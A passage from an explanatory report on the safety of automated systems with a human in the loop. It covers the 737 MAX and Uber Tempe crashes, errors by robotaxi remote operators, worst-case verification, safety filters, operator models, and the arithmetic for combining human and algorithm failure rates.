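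The small number of crews limits the conclusions even more. NUREG-0711 asks companies to validate the assumptions about important operator actions in the plant's risk model. If eight crews all complete an action in time, this is good evidence that the action is feasible and that crews use the expected strategy. But by the zero-error calculation used earlier, eight successes only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 31%, so they cannot confirm a figure of 1% in the risk model.

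A company validating a learned adviser could treat wrong recommendations as one of the automation failures in step 1. It would then have to decide how often they occur in the test, and that choice could affect the result as much as the adviser's design does.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving competing alarms out of a test. The aircraft had a rule-based automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Faulty sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

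The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing had classified mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four categories. The category determined how strict the safety requirements would be, much as controllability ratings do for cars. In choosing it, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately, without exceptional skill or strength.

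Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS controlled) as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. On the accident flights, the same sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first, while the simulator pilots had to respond to one fairly clear problem.

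On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They countered several nose-down movements, then switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. The crew on the flight that crashed countered more than 20 movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second movement, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and the data suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the final dive. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews matched the assumed response.

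Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slow to respond. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing had assumed a response time of about four seconds, which followed accepted certification standards. In a simulator test described in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, one of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than 10 seconds and found the condition "catastrophic". According to CBS News, the test took place in 2012 and six internal reports mentioned the result, but Boeing did not tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its customers.

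A single slow response can be evidence against an assumed response time. Suppose that the median was four seconds and that response times had the spread used earlier for drivers, σ = 0.4. Only about 1% of pilots would then need more than 10 seconds. If one pilot did, that would be reason to doubt the assumption and test more crews, unless Boeing had tested dozens of pilots and that pilot was the slowest.

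The FAA made a similar assumption after the first crash. It estimated that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to Representative Peter DeFazio in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the Ethiopian crew was the first to face the fault after that, the estimate implied only a 1% chance of a crash. One case cannot establish the true rate, partly because a crew that coped might never have appeared in the news.

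The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three directly concern the assumptions. Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, other manufacturers should do the same for their aircraft, and the FAA should inform foreign regulators. In two others, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses and to write these methods into its rules. In the last two, it called for design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and for a requirement to install these systems. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

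### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene. Because the car carried cameras and recorded its own decisions, the NTSB's investigators could reconstruct both sides of the failed takeover:

| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
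|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
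| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber designed the one-second pause to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The company relied on the operator to act in emergencies, but the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The shortest average takeover time in the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled was 0.69 seconds, so the alert came too late to help even a very attentive operator.

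The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Local police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped from 43 mph in about 21 metres, so braking that began slightly more than 1.1 seconds before impact would have avoided the collision. The pedestrian appears on video only about two seconds before impact, which would leave less than a second to react, but investigators who visited the site at night found that a person could see considerably farther than the video suggests.

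About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the Uber operator that its automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She would have passed a test consisting of such alerts. But she looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The company had cameras in its cars but rarely checked how operators behaved. It had also removed the second operator from each car, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice lapses in attention.

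Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators said that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Even so, those trips don't show how often operators fail to prevent a collision. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips does not mean that operators fail once in 50,000 attempts, because on most trips they probably never had a collision to prevent. Calculating the failure rate would require knowing how many times the car was heading for a collision, and nobody has published that number.

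### Errors by remote operators

Waymo's remote agents only give advice, but Tesla also lets remote operators drive its robotaxis, so an operator's mistake can directly cause a crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* summarises two cases in Austin, based on TechCrunch's reading of reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In July 2025, a remote operator took over after the safety monitor asked for help, then accelerated and drove up a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Each car had a safety monitor behind the wheel, who did not prevent the crash, and no passengers.

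In a later, third crash, in Houston, a remote operator drove a car from a dead-end road onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). All three crashes happened at low speed or did little reported harm, but they show that a remote operator can cause a stopped or slow-moving car to crash. The published accounts do not give a cause, but it may have been that a camera view makes distances and kerbs harder to judge.

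The clearest documented error by a remote assistant is the Waymo agent's wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin, described in the first section. According to the NTSB, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car. Four of the other five passed while the Waymo car was stopped, three of them before it sent its question. If the agent saw them, the moving traffic could have made "No" seem more plausible. The traffic would then be a misleading cue that affects several people at once, but the investigation has not yet established why the agent gave that answer.

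The incident happened a month after Waymo told NHTSA about a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update, and the Austin school district had documented 19, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). These 19 cannot all be counted as errors by remote agents, because the published findings describe an agent's wrong answer in only one case, and in some cases the software may never have sent a request for help.

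### The missing denominator

These incidents do not yield an error rate, because the companies do not publish how often their remote staff intervene. Suppose the answer in Austin was the only wrong one Waymo's agents had ever given about a school bus. The error rate would be 0.5% if the agents had answered 200 such questions and 0.0005% if they had answered 200,000, and the public record is consistent with either figure.

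Successful interventions also leave little public record. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Those details are public because investigators examined the collision. If an agent prevents a crash, there is usually nothing to investigate, so a collection of public cases will overrepresent failures.

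Even the count of failures depends on the reporting rules. The school-bus error caused no crash, so a crash database would leave it out. The Houston crash was the first that Tesla filed under the operator category "Remote", so a search of that category would have missed the two earlier ones. Tesla had also asked the regulator to keep parts of its crash reports confidential. Two companies with equally reliable operators could therefore appear very different, or one company could appear to get worse after it started filing crashes under the correct category.

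Companies could repair most of this with data that they already hold or could easily collect:

- The number of requests of each type, such as questions about school buses, with the time taken to answer and the number that went unanswered.
- The number and length of remote takeovers, including the uneventful ones.
- An independent check of a random sample of answers against the video. If 6 out of 3,000 answers were wrong, the error rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%.
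- The action that the software would have taken without the answer. This would show how often agents corrected the software, how often they misled it and how often both were wrong.
- A shared definition of remote involvement, for example any advice or control in the 30 seconds before an incident.

The random sample would need extra cases from rare situations, since 3,000 ordinary answers might not include any involving a school bus. Analysts could then weight each type of case by how often it occurs.

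Recording interventions need not burden the operator. After an operator took over, Uber's test cars already showed two icons, one for potentially hazardous events and one for non-hazardous events, and the operator pressed one. A count of these presses would have left out hazards that operators failed to notice, so the company would still have needed to review video from uneventful drives.

Companies could also insert tests into daily work. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A remote-assistance centre could mix recorded scenes with known answers into agents' live requests, and keep their replies to these scenes from reaching any car. This would measure the errors staff make during normal shifts, including when they are tired, and the company would know exactly how many opportunities for error the tests contained. The tests would have to be few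 enough not to delay live requests, and dangerous scenes rare enough that agents don't come to expect them.

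## Worst-case analysis of the algorithm with a human in the loop

Better operating records could show how often operators fail, but some dangerous situations are too rare to appear in any record. Engineers can instead calculate a worst-case bound for the algorithm. When a person is part of the control loop, engineers must also specify what that person might do, and the bound holds only for the behavior they specify.

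### Three ways to find the worst behaviour

*Reachability analysis* finds every state from which some allowed disturbance can force a failure, whatever the controller does. For example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v* needs *v*²/12 metres to stop if it can always brake at 6 m/s², so at 20 m/s it will crash from any distance under 33 m. If a wet road might reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the car may need 50 m. A worst-case analysis then treats every distance under 50 m as unsafe, although the car could often stop from 40 m.

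Most machines have no such simple formula, so a computer calculates the lost states step by step. Let *g*(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values meaning failure. If *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is the next state after command *u* and disturbance *w*, the margin that the controller can guarantee for the whole future is

*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)) }

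The guaranteed margin, *V*, is therefore the smaller of the present margin, *g*, and the best margin available from the next step onwards. The computer starts with *V* equal to *g* at every point on a grid of states and recalculates *V* until the values stop changing. The lost states are those where *V* is negative.

With 100 points per variable, the grid needs a trillion points for six variables, and six is about the most that current grid methods can handle, according to Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) in *Safety with Agency*. Their racing simulator describes the car and its surroundings with 133 numbers, so they trained a neural network to approximate *V*. Training took more than three weeks. The approximation can be wrong, so the proof no longer holds unless someone verifies the network separately.

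*Formal verification* of a neural-network controller proves that its output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. Suppose part of a network calculates *y* = r(*x*) − r(*x* − 1), where r(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, so the limit holds. A method that takes little compute bounds each term separately. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the method can only show that *y* is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5.

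Engineers can tighten the bound by dividing the range of *x* into four equal parts and repeating the calculation for each. The largest bound is then exactly 1.5, which completes the proof. But with 10 inputs, dividing each range into four parts produces about a million combinations. Exact methods consider every pattern of "on" (positive) and "off" units, and *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Engineers also have to combine a proof about the network with a model of the machine, because a command within its limits can still cause a crash if it comes at the wrong moment.

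*Failure search* runs the controller in a simulator, scores each run by how close it came to failure, and adjusts the disturbances to make the next run worse. If one disturbance pattern in a million causes a failure, 10,000 random runs have about a 1% chance of finding it, and a guided search may find it much sooner. But the share of guided runs that fail doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in use, because the search looks for failures. Oh and colleagues used a similar technique to create difficult training cases. In some episodes, a program chose the driving command with the lowest estimated safety value, which pushed the car towards a crash.

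| Method | What it produces | Can it prove there are no failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | The states from which failure is possible | Yes, for the modelled machine and the stated disturbances |
| Formal verification | A proof that the network's output stays within a limit, or no answer | Yes, for the stated limit and inputs, and for the whole system only with a model of the machine |
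| Failure search | Examples of failure | No |

### From analysis to a safety filter

Engineers can also use these methods while the machine is running. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that let an untrusted controller run and switch to a trusted backup when necessary. A popular rule is to simulate the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switch to the backup if the simulation ends in failure.

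Miller and colleagues show that this rule doesn't guarantee safety. At 20 m/s, a one-second simulation covers 20 m, so it shows no collision with an obstacle 25 m away. The untrusted controller stays active, although the car already needs 33 m to stop. The system must switch while the backup can still keep the machine safe. Switching at that boundary is safe but sometimes needlessly early, so they used reinforcement learning to find a better rule. In most of their test scenarios, the learned rule allowed significantly more use of the untrusted controller than existing methods did.

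A safety filter can also correct a command gradually instead of switching controllers. Let *h*(*x*) be a function that is at least 0 in safe states. The *control barrier condition* requires every command to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary, it may fall only slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one. The filter finds the command closest to the operator's that meets the condition.

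For the car, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, or *d* − *v*²/12. If the acceleration is *a*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *a*/6), and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ 6(α*h*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the highest acceleration that the filter allows at 20 m/s. Negative values mean that the car must brake.

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Limit with α = 0.5 per second | Limit with α = 2 per second |
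|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 67 m | +4.0 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 73 m | 40 m | 0 | No practical limit |
| 50 m | 17 m | −3.5 m/s² | +4.0 m/s² |
| 43 m | 10 m | −4.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 33 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

A driver who holds a steady speed would first feel the filter at 73 m with the lower α and at 43 m with the higher one. In theory both filters prevent the crash, but the one that acts later leaves less room for sensor error or delay. Both also depend on the available braking. If the road allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the car can't brake as hard as the filter requires at 33 m, and the guarantee fails.

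### Three ways to represent the operator

The most cautious approach is to treat the operator as an *adversary within bounds*, who may give any command within stated limits, including the most harmful one. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, designed a filter on this basis. They model the machine as

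*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + *Ew*ₖ

where *x* is the state, *u* the command and *w* a disturbance of limited size. Before operation, a computer calculates a set of states from which some available command always keeps the machine inside the set, whatever the disturbance. During operation, the filter picks the command closest to the operator's that also keeps the machine inside.

The operator can then push the joystick in any direction at any time without causing a collision, regardless of their skill, attention or intentions. The guarantee assumes that the machine starts inside the set, that the equation describes it correctly, that disturbances stay within their limits and that the filter can always override the operator.

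A second option is to represent the operator as a *random process fitted to data*. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, consider a wheelchair user who has to cross a room without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner that moves at random. From people's commands in a simulation, they estimated the probability σₕ that a user gives each command in each situation. They then calculated how to change these probabilities as little as possible while keeping the chance of completing the task safely above a chosen level. The wheelchair follows a blend of the user's strategy and the algorithm's, σₐ:

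σ = *b*σₕ + (1 − *b*)σₐ

The weight *b* can differ between situations, so the algorithm can have more influence near the vacuum cleaner.

This guarantee holds only if users keep choosing commands with the estimated probabilities. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 demonstrations are enough to estimate a user's chance of success to within 0.05, with 99% confidence. The figure follows from a standard formula for independent samples, *n* = ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.05²). Halving the permitted error to 0.025 would take about 4,240 demonstrations. Cubuktepe and colleagues count each command as one demonstration, but successive commands from the same person are not independent, so the number needed is probably higher. The wheelchair study had only five participants.

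Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta (2025), in *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers*, object to models that treat human input as random external noise, because people respond to what the machine does, as when a driver brakes after the car swerves. Their model has one part for spontaneous actions and another for responses to events. They prove that the controller meets its safety requirements with probability at least *p* if the operator's actions stay within a region defined by the model. The theorem gives no probability for an operator whose actions fall outside that region.

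The third option is a *fixed strategy*, in which the operator follows a known rule, such as braking 1.5 seconds after an alarm. More elaborate versions come from game theory. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) start with an operator who ignores the robot's contribution. They calculate the robot's best response to that operator, then the response of an operator who expects this robot, and so on. This produces a small set of possible human strategies.

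While the robot and operator work together, the robot compares the machine's movements with those that each strategy predicts. It updates the probability of each strategy, giving recent observations more weight, and chooses its action in response to all of them. In simulations, responding to all the strategies lowered the robot's accumulated cost compared with responding only to the most likely one. But Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify behaviour outside the collection. An operator who panics or misreads the display may match none of the strategies, and the robot would still assign all the probability to them. The researchers tested the method only with simulated operators, so its performance with people is unknown.

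### An operator who takes three seconds

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the operator has to notice an obstacle and brake. Braking takes 33 m, and the car travels another 20 m for each second the operator takes to react. If the engineers assume the operator always reacts within 1.5 seconds, the car needs at most 33 + 30 = 63 m to stop.

An operator who takes 3 seconds needs 93 m. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to this operator. The car covers 60 m before braking begins, so it hits an obstacle 63 m away at about 19 m/s, almost full speed. Even if the operator takes 2 seconds, only half a second over the limit, the car hits it at 11 m/s. The bound must also cover how hard the operator brakes. An operator who reacts in 1.5 seconds but brakes at 4 m/s² needs 80 m.

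For the random process, the table uses the earlier lognormal example of takeover times, with a median of 2.5 seconds and σ = 0.4.

| Representation | Assumption about the operator | Distance needed | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | Reacts after exactly 1.5 s | 63 m | An operator who follows the rule |
| Adversary within bounds | Reacts at any time up to 1.5 s | 63 m | Every operator within the bound |
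| Adversary within wider bounds | Reacts at any time up to 3 s | 93 m | Every operator within the bound |
| Random process | Follows the fitted distribution | 130 m | 95% of takeovers |
| Random process | Follows the fitted distribution | 160 m | 99% of takeovers |
| Adversary without bounds | May never react | None is enough | Nothing |

The fixed strategy and the 1.5-second adversary require the same distance because an earlier reaction is always safer here. In other tasks, acting too early can also cause harm, and the adversary then requires a larger margin than the fixed strategy does. The random process requires the longest distances in this example because the fitted distribution includes slow drivers. About 90% of the drivers in that distribution take longer than 1.5 seconds, so the bounded adversary's distance is shorter because its bound is optimistic.

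The last row applies only if safety depends on the operator's action. If the car detects the obstacle and a filter brakes at 33 m, the operator's reaction time does not affect safety. Assuming worst-case operator behavior therefore restricts the system little when a filter can override every mistake, but severely when the operator is the only safeguard.

### People using safety filters

Oh and colleagues tested their filter with 83 people, who drove a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit against one opponent. The new "human-centred" filter was assigned to 29 people, a conventional last-resort filter to another 29, and no filter to the remaining 25. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition and five more without help. All were told that they might receive AI assistance, which makes it less likely that expecting help explains the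 differences between the groups.

Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how safe the car was. The last-resort filter took full control when the estimated safety value reached zero. The human-centred filter stayed as close to the driver's command as it could while meeting a version of the barrier condition, which required each command to preserve at least 70% of the current safety value.

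Drivers with the human-centred filter left the track significantly less often than those without a filter, and had almost no failures overall. The reduction in collisions was not significant, and neither was any safety difference between the two filters. The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it made smaller changes, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on controls that each ran from −1 to 1. Drivers also felt more in control with the human-centred filter, which suggests that the size and abruptness of corrections matter more to people than their number.

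These results do not establish a very low failure rate. The 29 drivers spent a total of 290 minutes with the human-centred filter. Even with no failures, this would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.6 per hour. The filter's safety is also unproven, because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the neural network. When Oh and colleagues let the filter search all possible commands, relying on the network alone, its safety record was unsatisfactory, so they limited the search to blends of the driver's command and that of a separately trained emergency policy.

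The filter that Chaubey and colleagues tested does have a proof. In their experiment, 66 people used a joystick to guide a simulated robot past obstacles to a series of goals, once with the filter and once without. None of the 66 runs with the filter had a collision, which by itself would only rule out a collision rate above about 4.4% per run. The proof gives much stronger assurance, but only for a machine that matches the equation, as the simulated robot did.

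A real machine has to meet the same assumptions. Chaubey and colleagues also used the filter on a robot arm that moved a 19 mm peg through 32 mm passages. They allowed for position errors of up to 3 mm, a limit they found by experiment, and ran five trials without a collision. That limit is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and a larger error could occur later.

Participants in the maze experiment finished faster with the filter, even though the researchers excluded time lost to collisions from the unassisted results. They also reported a lower workload and rated the robot as following their actions more accurately, although the filter sometimes changed their commands. Operators' feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that they know when a filter is acting.

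Some of the gain in speed came from a change in behaviour. One participant described choosing shorter, more aggressive routes with the filter and slower, more cautious ones without it. This is reasonable as long as the filter works, but if a sensor failed, the robot would be closer to an obstacle and moving faster than it would have been under an unassisted operator.

Participants who used the filter first were also slower when they later worked without it than people who started without it, although their earlier practice would be expected to make them faster. Chaubey and colleagues see this as a possible sign of reliance. There is a similar hint in the racing study, where both groups that had used a filter were slightly slower in the final session than the group that never had one, but the difference was not significant. Laps took about three minutes, so a five-minute session had time for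 only one full lap, too little to measure a modest loss of skill.

A third group, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), adjusted the filter to the operator's attention in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*. In a flight simulator, 21 people carried out surveillance missions. An automatic pilot flew the aircraft while the operator chose where to go and identified 15 or 20 ships. Some ships were hostile and damaged the aircraft if it came within range. Each participant completed missions with no filter, with a fixed barrier (α = 0.1) and with a barrier that changed with their gaze. While they looked at the main display, α could rise to 10, so the aircraft could approach danger faster. When they looked away, α fell back towards 0.1.

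| Filter | Mean mission time | Damage to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 229 s | Common, especially with 20 ships |
| Fixed barrier | 367 s | Almost none |
| Gaze-adjusted barrier | 241 s | Almost none |

Compared with no filter, the fixed barrier made missions 60% longer and the gaze-adjusted barrier made them 5% longer, though the 5% increase was not significant. This does not show that measuring gaze helped, because the gaze-adjusted barrier was never stricter than the fixed one and was often much looser. A fixed barrier with a higher α might have saved as much time. A fairer comparison would include a fixed barrier set to the gaze-adjusted barrier's average α.

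The test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle show that gaze is also an uncertain guide to attention. In theory, a wrong reading would not make this filter unsafe, since any positive α keeps the aircraft out of the danger zone. But when some participants took the ordinary step of changing their destination while flying at full speed along the edge of a zone, the computer found no command that satisfied the condition. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues had assumed that such a command always exists and left the proof for future work.

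### Too cautious or too fragile

Critics of adversarial models argue that a machine that prepares for the worst possible human behaviour may be too cautious to be useful. The longer flight missions show how much a strict filter can impair performance, although that strictness came from a low α rather than from a model of the operator. In a more direct example, Oh and colleagues chose not to treat the rival driver as an adversary, because an adversary could swerve into the car at any moment and the only safe choice would be never to overtake. This made racing possible, but it meant they could not guarantee that there would be no collisions.

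The usual alternative to worst-case analysis is to fit a model to what people normally do. Proponents of worst-case analysis reply that such a model fails when behaviour changes, and that the filter itself can cause the change. A model fitted to data from unassisted operators in the maze would have predicted slow, cautious routes, but people with the filter chose faster and riskier ones. Engineers could collect new data from assisted operators, but the operators' reliance on the filter may keep growing for months after data collection ends.

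A modest change in operator behavior can invalidate a probabilistic guarantee. In the stopping example, 130 m was enough for 95% of takeovers. If drivers came to trust the car more and their median reaction time rose from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, the share who could not stop within that distance would rise from 5% to about 21%. Engineers could not detect this change from the original calculation, so those who use a fitted model need to keep measuring operators after the system enters service.

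Some researchers try to reduce the caution of worst-case analysis without relying entirely on a fitted model. Oh and colleagues describe filters that adjust the range of human behaviour they guard against according to how certain the machine's predictions of the person are. These filters can be less restrictive with a predictable operator, but they still need a safe response when the prediction is wrong.

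For the stopping car, a simple deadline would provide such a guarantee. If the car detects the obstacle at 63 m and the operator has not braked after 1.5 seconds, 33 m remain, which is just enough for the car to stop by itself. The 1.5 seconds would then be a limit the car enforces, so the guarantee would also cover an operator who takes three seconds. It would still depend on the car detecting the obstacle and braking at 6 m/s².

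## Comparing and combining human and algorithmic failure rates

Engineers often have a bound on the algorithm's failure rate and an average for the operator's. To decide whether the operator makes the system safer, they need both figures in the same form and a way to combine them.

### Three fair comparisons

Suppose an automatic braking system and a group of drivers respond to the same obstacles. The system's figures below are made up, and the drivers' response times follow the lognormal distribution from the earlier example, with a median of 2.5 seconds and σ = 0.4.

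| Response time | Braking system | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |
| 99th percentile | 1.5 s | 6.3 s |
| Proven bound | 4 s | None |

The drivers are about five times slower than the system on average and four times slower at the 99th percentile. Comparing the drivers' mean of 2.7 seconds with the system's bound of 4 seconds would make the drivers look faster. The bound covers conditions that may never occur, while about 12% of the drivers take longer than 4 seconds.

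It is also easy to mistakenly compare a worst-case figure with a typical one when using published data. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the driverless-taxi company Zoox gave a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds between car and remote agent, and Waymo gave a typical delay of 250 milliseconds for its agents abroad. These figures don't show which company's link is faster, because Waymo's worst case could easily be longer than Zoox's.

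Comparing the same percentile for both avoids this problem. Comparing bounds also avoids it, but an operator has a bound only if the system enforces one, such as the braking deadline in the previous section.

For a fair comparison, the human and the algorithm must also face the same situations. Suppose an algorithm handles 900 easy situations and passes 100 hard ones to an operator. The algorithm fails in 0.5% of its situations and the operator in 10%, so the operator looks 20 times worse. But if the algorithm would have failed in 20% of the hard situations, the operator halved the failures in those situations. Engineers can check by running the algorithm on the hard situations in a simulator.

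An algorithm's measured safety advantage over human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that Waymo's cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The comparison group includes people who drive very badly, and many safety experts would prefer to compare the cars with professional drivers or people driving carefully. If careful drivers crash half as often as drivers in general, Waymo's cars crash 36% less often than careful drivers. The cars also had remote agents available, so their crash rate already measures the combined performance of human and algorithm.

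### Models of a careful driver

A *reference model* replaces the mixture of real drivers with one simulated driver. UN Regulation 157, the rule for Level 3 lane keeping, includes a model of a "competent and careful" human driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds. The automated car must avoid any crash that the model driver would have avoided, and other crashes count as unpreventable.

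If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the model driver closes 11.5 m before braking and another 9.5 m before the speeds match, so a gap of 21 m is just enough to avoid a collision. An automated car that starts braking after 0.5 seconds needs only 14.5 m, so it would have 6.5 m to spare.

The model represents someone already driving and watching the road. In the lognormal example, only about 3% of drivers would take over within 1.15 seconds, so the model should not stand in for an operator who has to take over.

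Waymo has its own reference model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). Its response time varies with how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would expect, and Waymo's researchers fitted it to recorded human responses in real crashes and near-crashes. In 2022 they placed the model and Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 75% and 93% for the software.

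The obvious criticism is that Waymo chose the benchmark, built the simulator and supplied the software being tested. Even a small change in a reference model can affect the result. If the driver in Regulation 157 took 1.5 seconds to start braking instead of 1.15, the required gap would rise from 21 m to 24.5 m, and every crash with a gap between those distances would become "unpreventable". Waymo can reply that it published its method and that a driver who never looks away is a stricter standard than the average motorist. That is a fair defence of the model, but the result is still weak evidence. In a set of 16 crashes, for instance, 75% and 62.5% would be 12 and 10 crashes, too small a difference to show that the software is better. A regulator could settle much of the dispute by specifying the model and choosing the crashes itself.

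### When both fail

A safeguard matters only when the thing it guards against happens. Suppose an algorithm fails in 10 of 10,000 situations, and an operator who reviews all 10,000 fails in 500, or 5%. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the operator would also fail in 5% of the algorithm's 10 failures, which is 0.5 on average. If the operator fails in 40% of them, both fail in 4. In general,

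P(both fail) = P(algorithm fails) × P(operator fails, given that the algorithm failed)

The last term is the conditional failure probability. When it is 0.4, the joint failure probability is 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, which is eight times the figure under independence.

The operator's overall error rate is almost no guide to how often the operator errs when the algorithm fails. Only 4 of the operator's 500 errors occur in the 10 cases where the algorithm fails, and the number would rise only to 10 if the operator missed every one. Without evidence about how the failures are related, the joint failure rate could be anything from 0 to 10 in 10,000.

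The conditional probability can be high even if the operator does not copy the algorithm. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 situations are hard for both the operator and the algorithm, perhaps because of fog. The algorithm fails in 8 of these and in 2 of the other 9,900. The operator fails in half of the hard situations and in 4.5% of the others. Even if the failures are unrelated within each group, the expected number of joint failures is 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.045, or about 4, nearly all of them in the hard situations. Showing the operator the algorithm's answer could raise the number further.

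Researchers can estimate the conditional probability that an operator misses an algorithm's failure by planting errors, provided these resemble the algorithm's real failures. If 40 of 100 operators miss a planted error, the 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 50%. The algorithm's failure rate may then be the larger source of uncertainty. Ten failures in 10,000 trials are consistent with a true rate of 5 to 18 in 10,000, so even with the conditional probability fixed at 40%, the joint failure rate could be from 2 to 7 in 10,000.

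The formula also leaves out failures that the operator causes. In this example the operator prevents 6 of the algorithm's 10 failures. If the operator also turns 1 in 1,000 sound actions into harmful ones, that adds about 10 failures, for a total of 14, and the system would be safer without the operator. A complete estimate therefore has two terms:

P(system fails) = P(both fail) + P(algorithm is right) × P(operator causes a failure, given that it is right)

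The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would belong in the second term if the car would otherwise have stayed where it was.

### Operators who are busy elsewhere

An operator who would have given the right answer is no help while busy with another machine. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and one operator answers them in order. If an answer takes *s* minutes on average and the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, the mean wait is

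*W* = *s*ρ / (1 − ρ)

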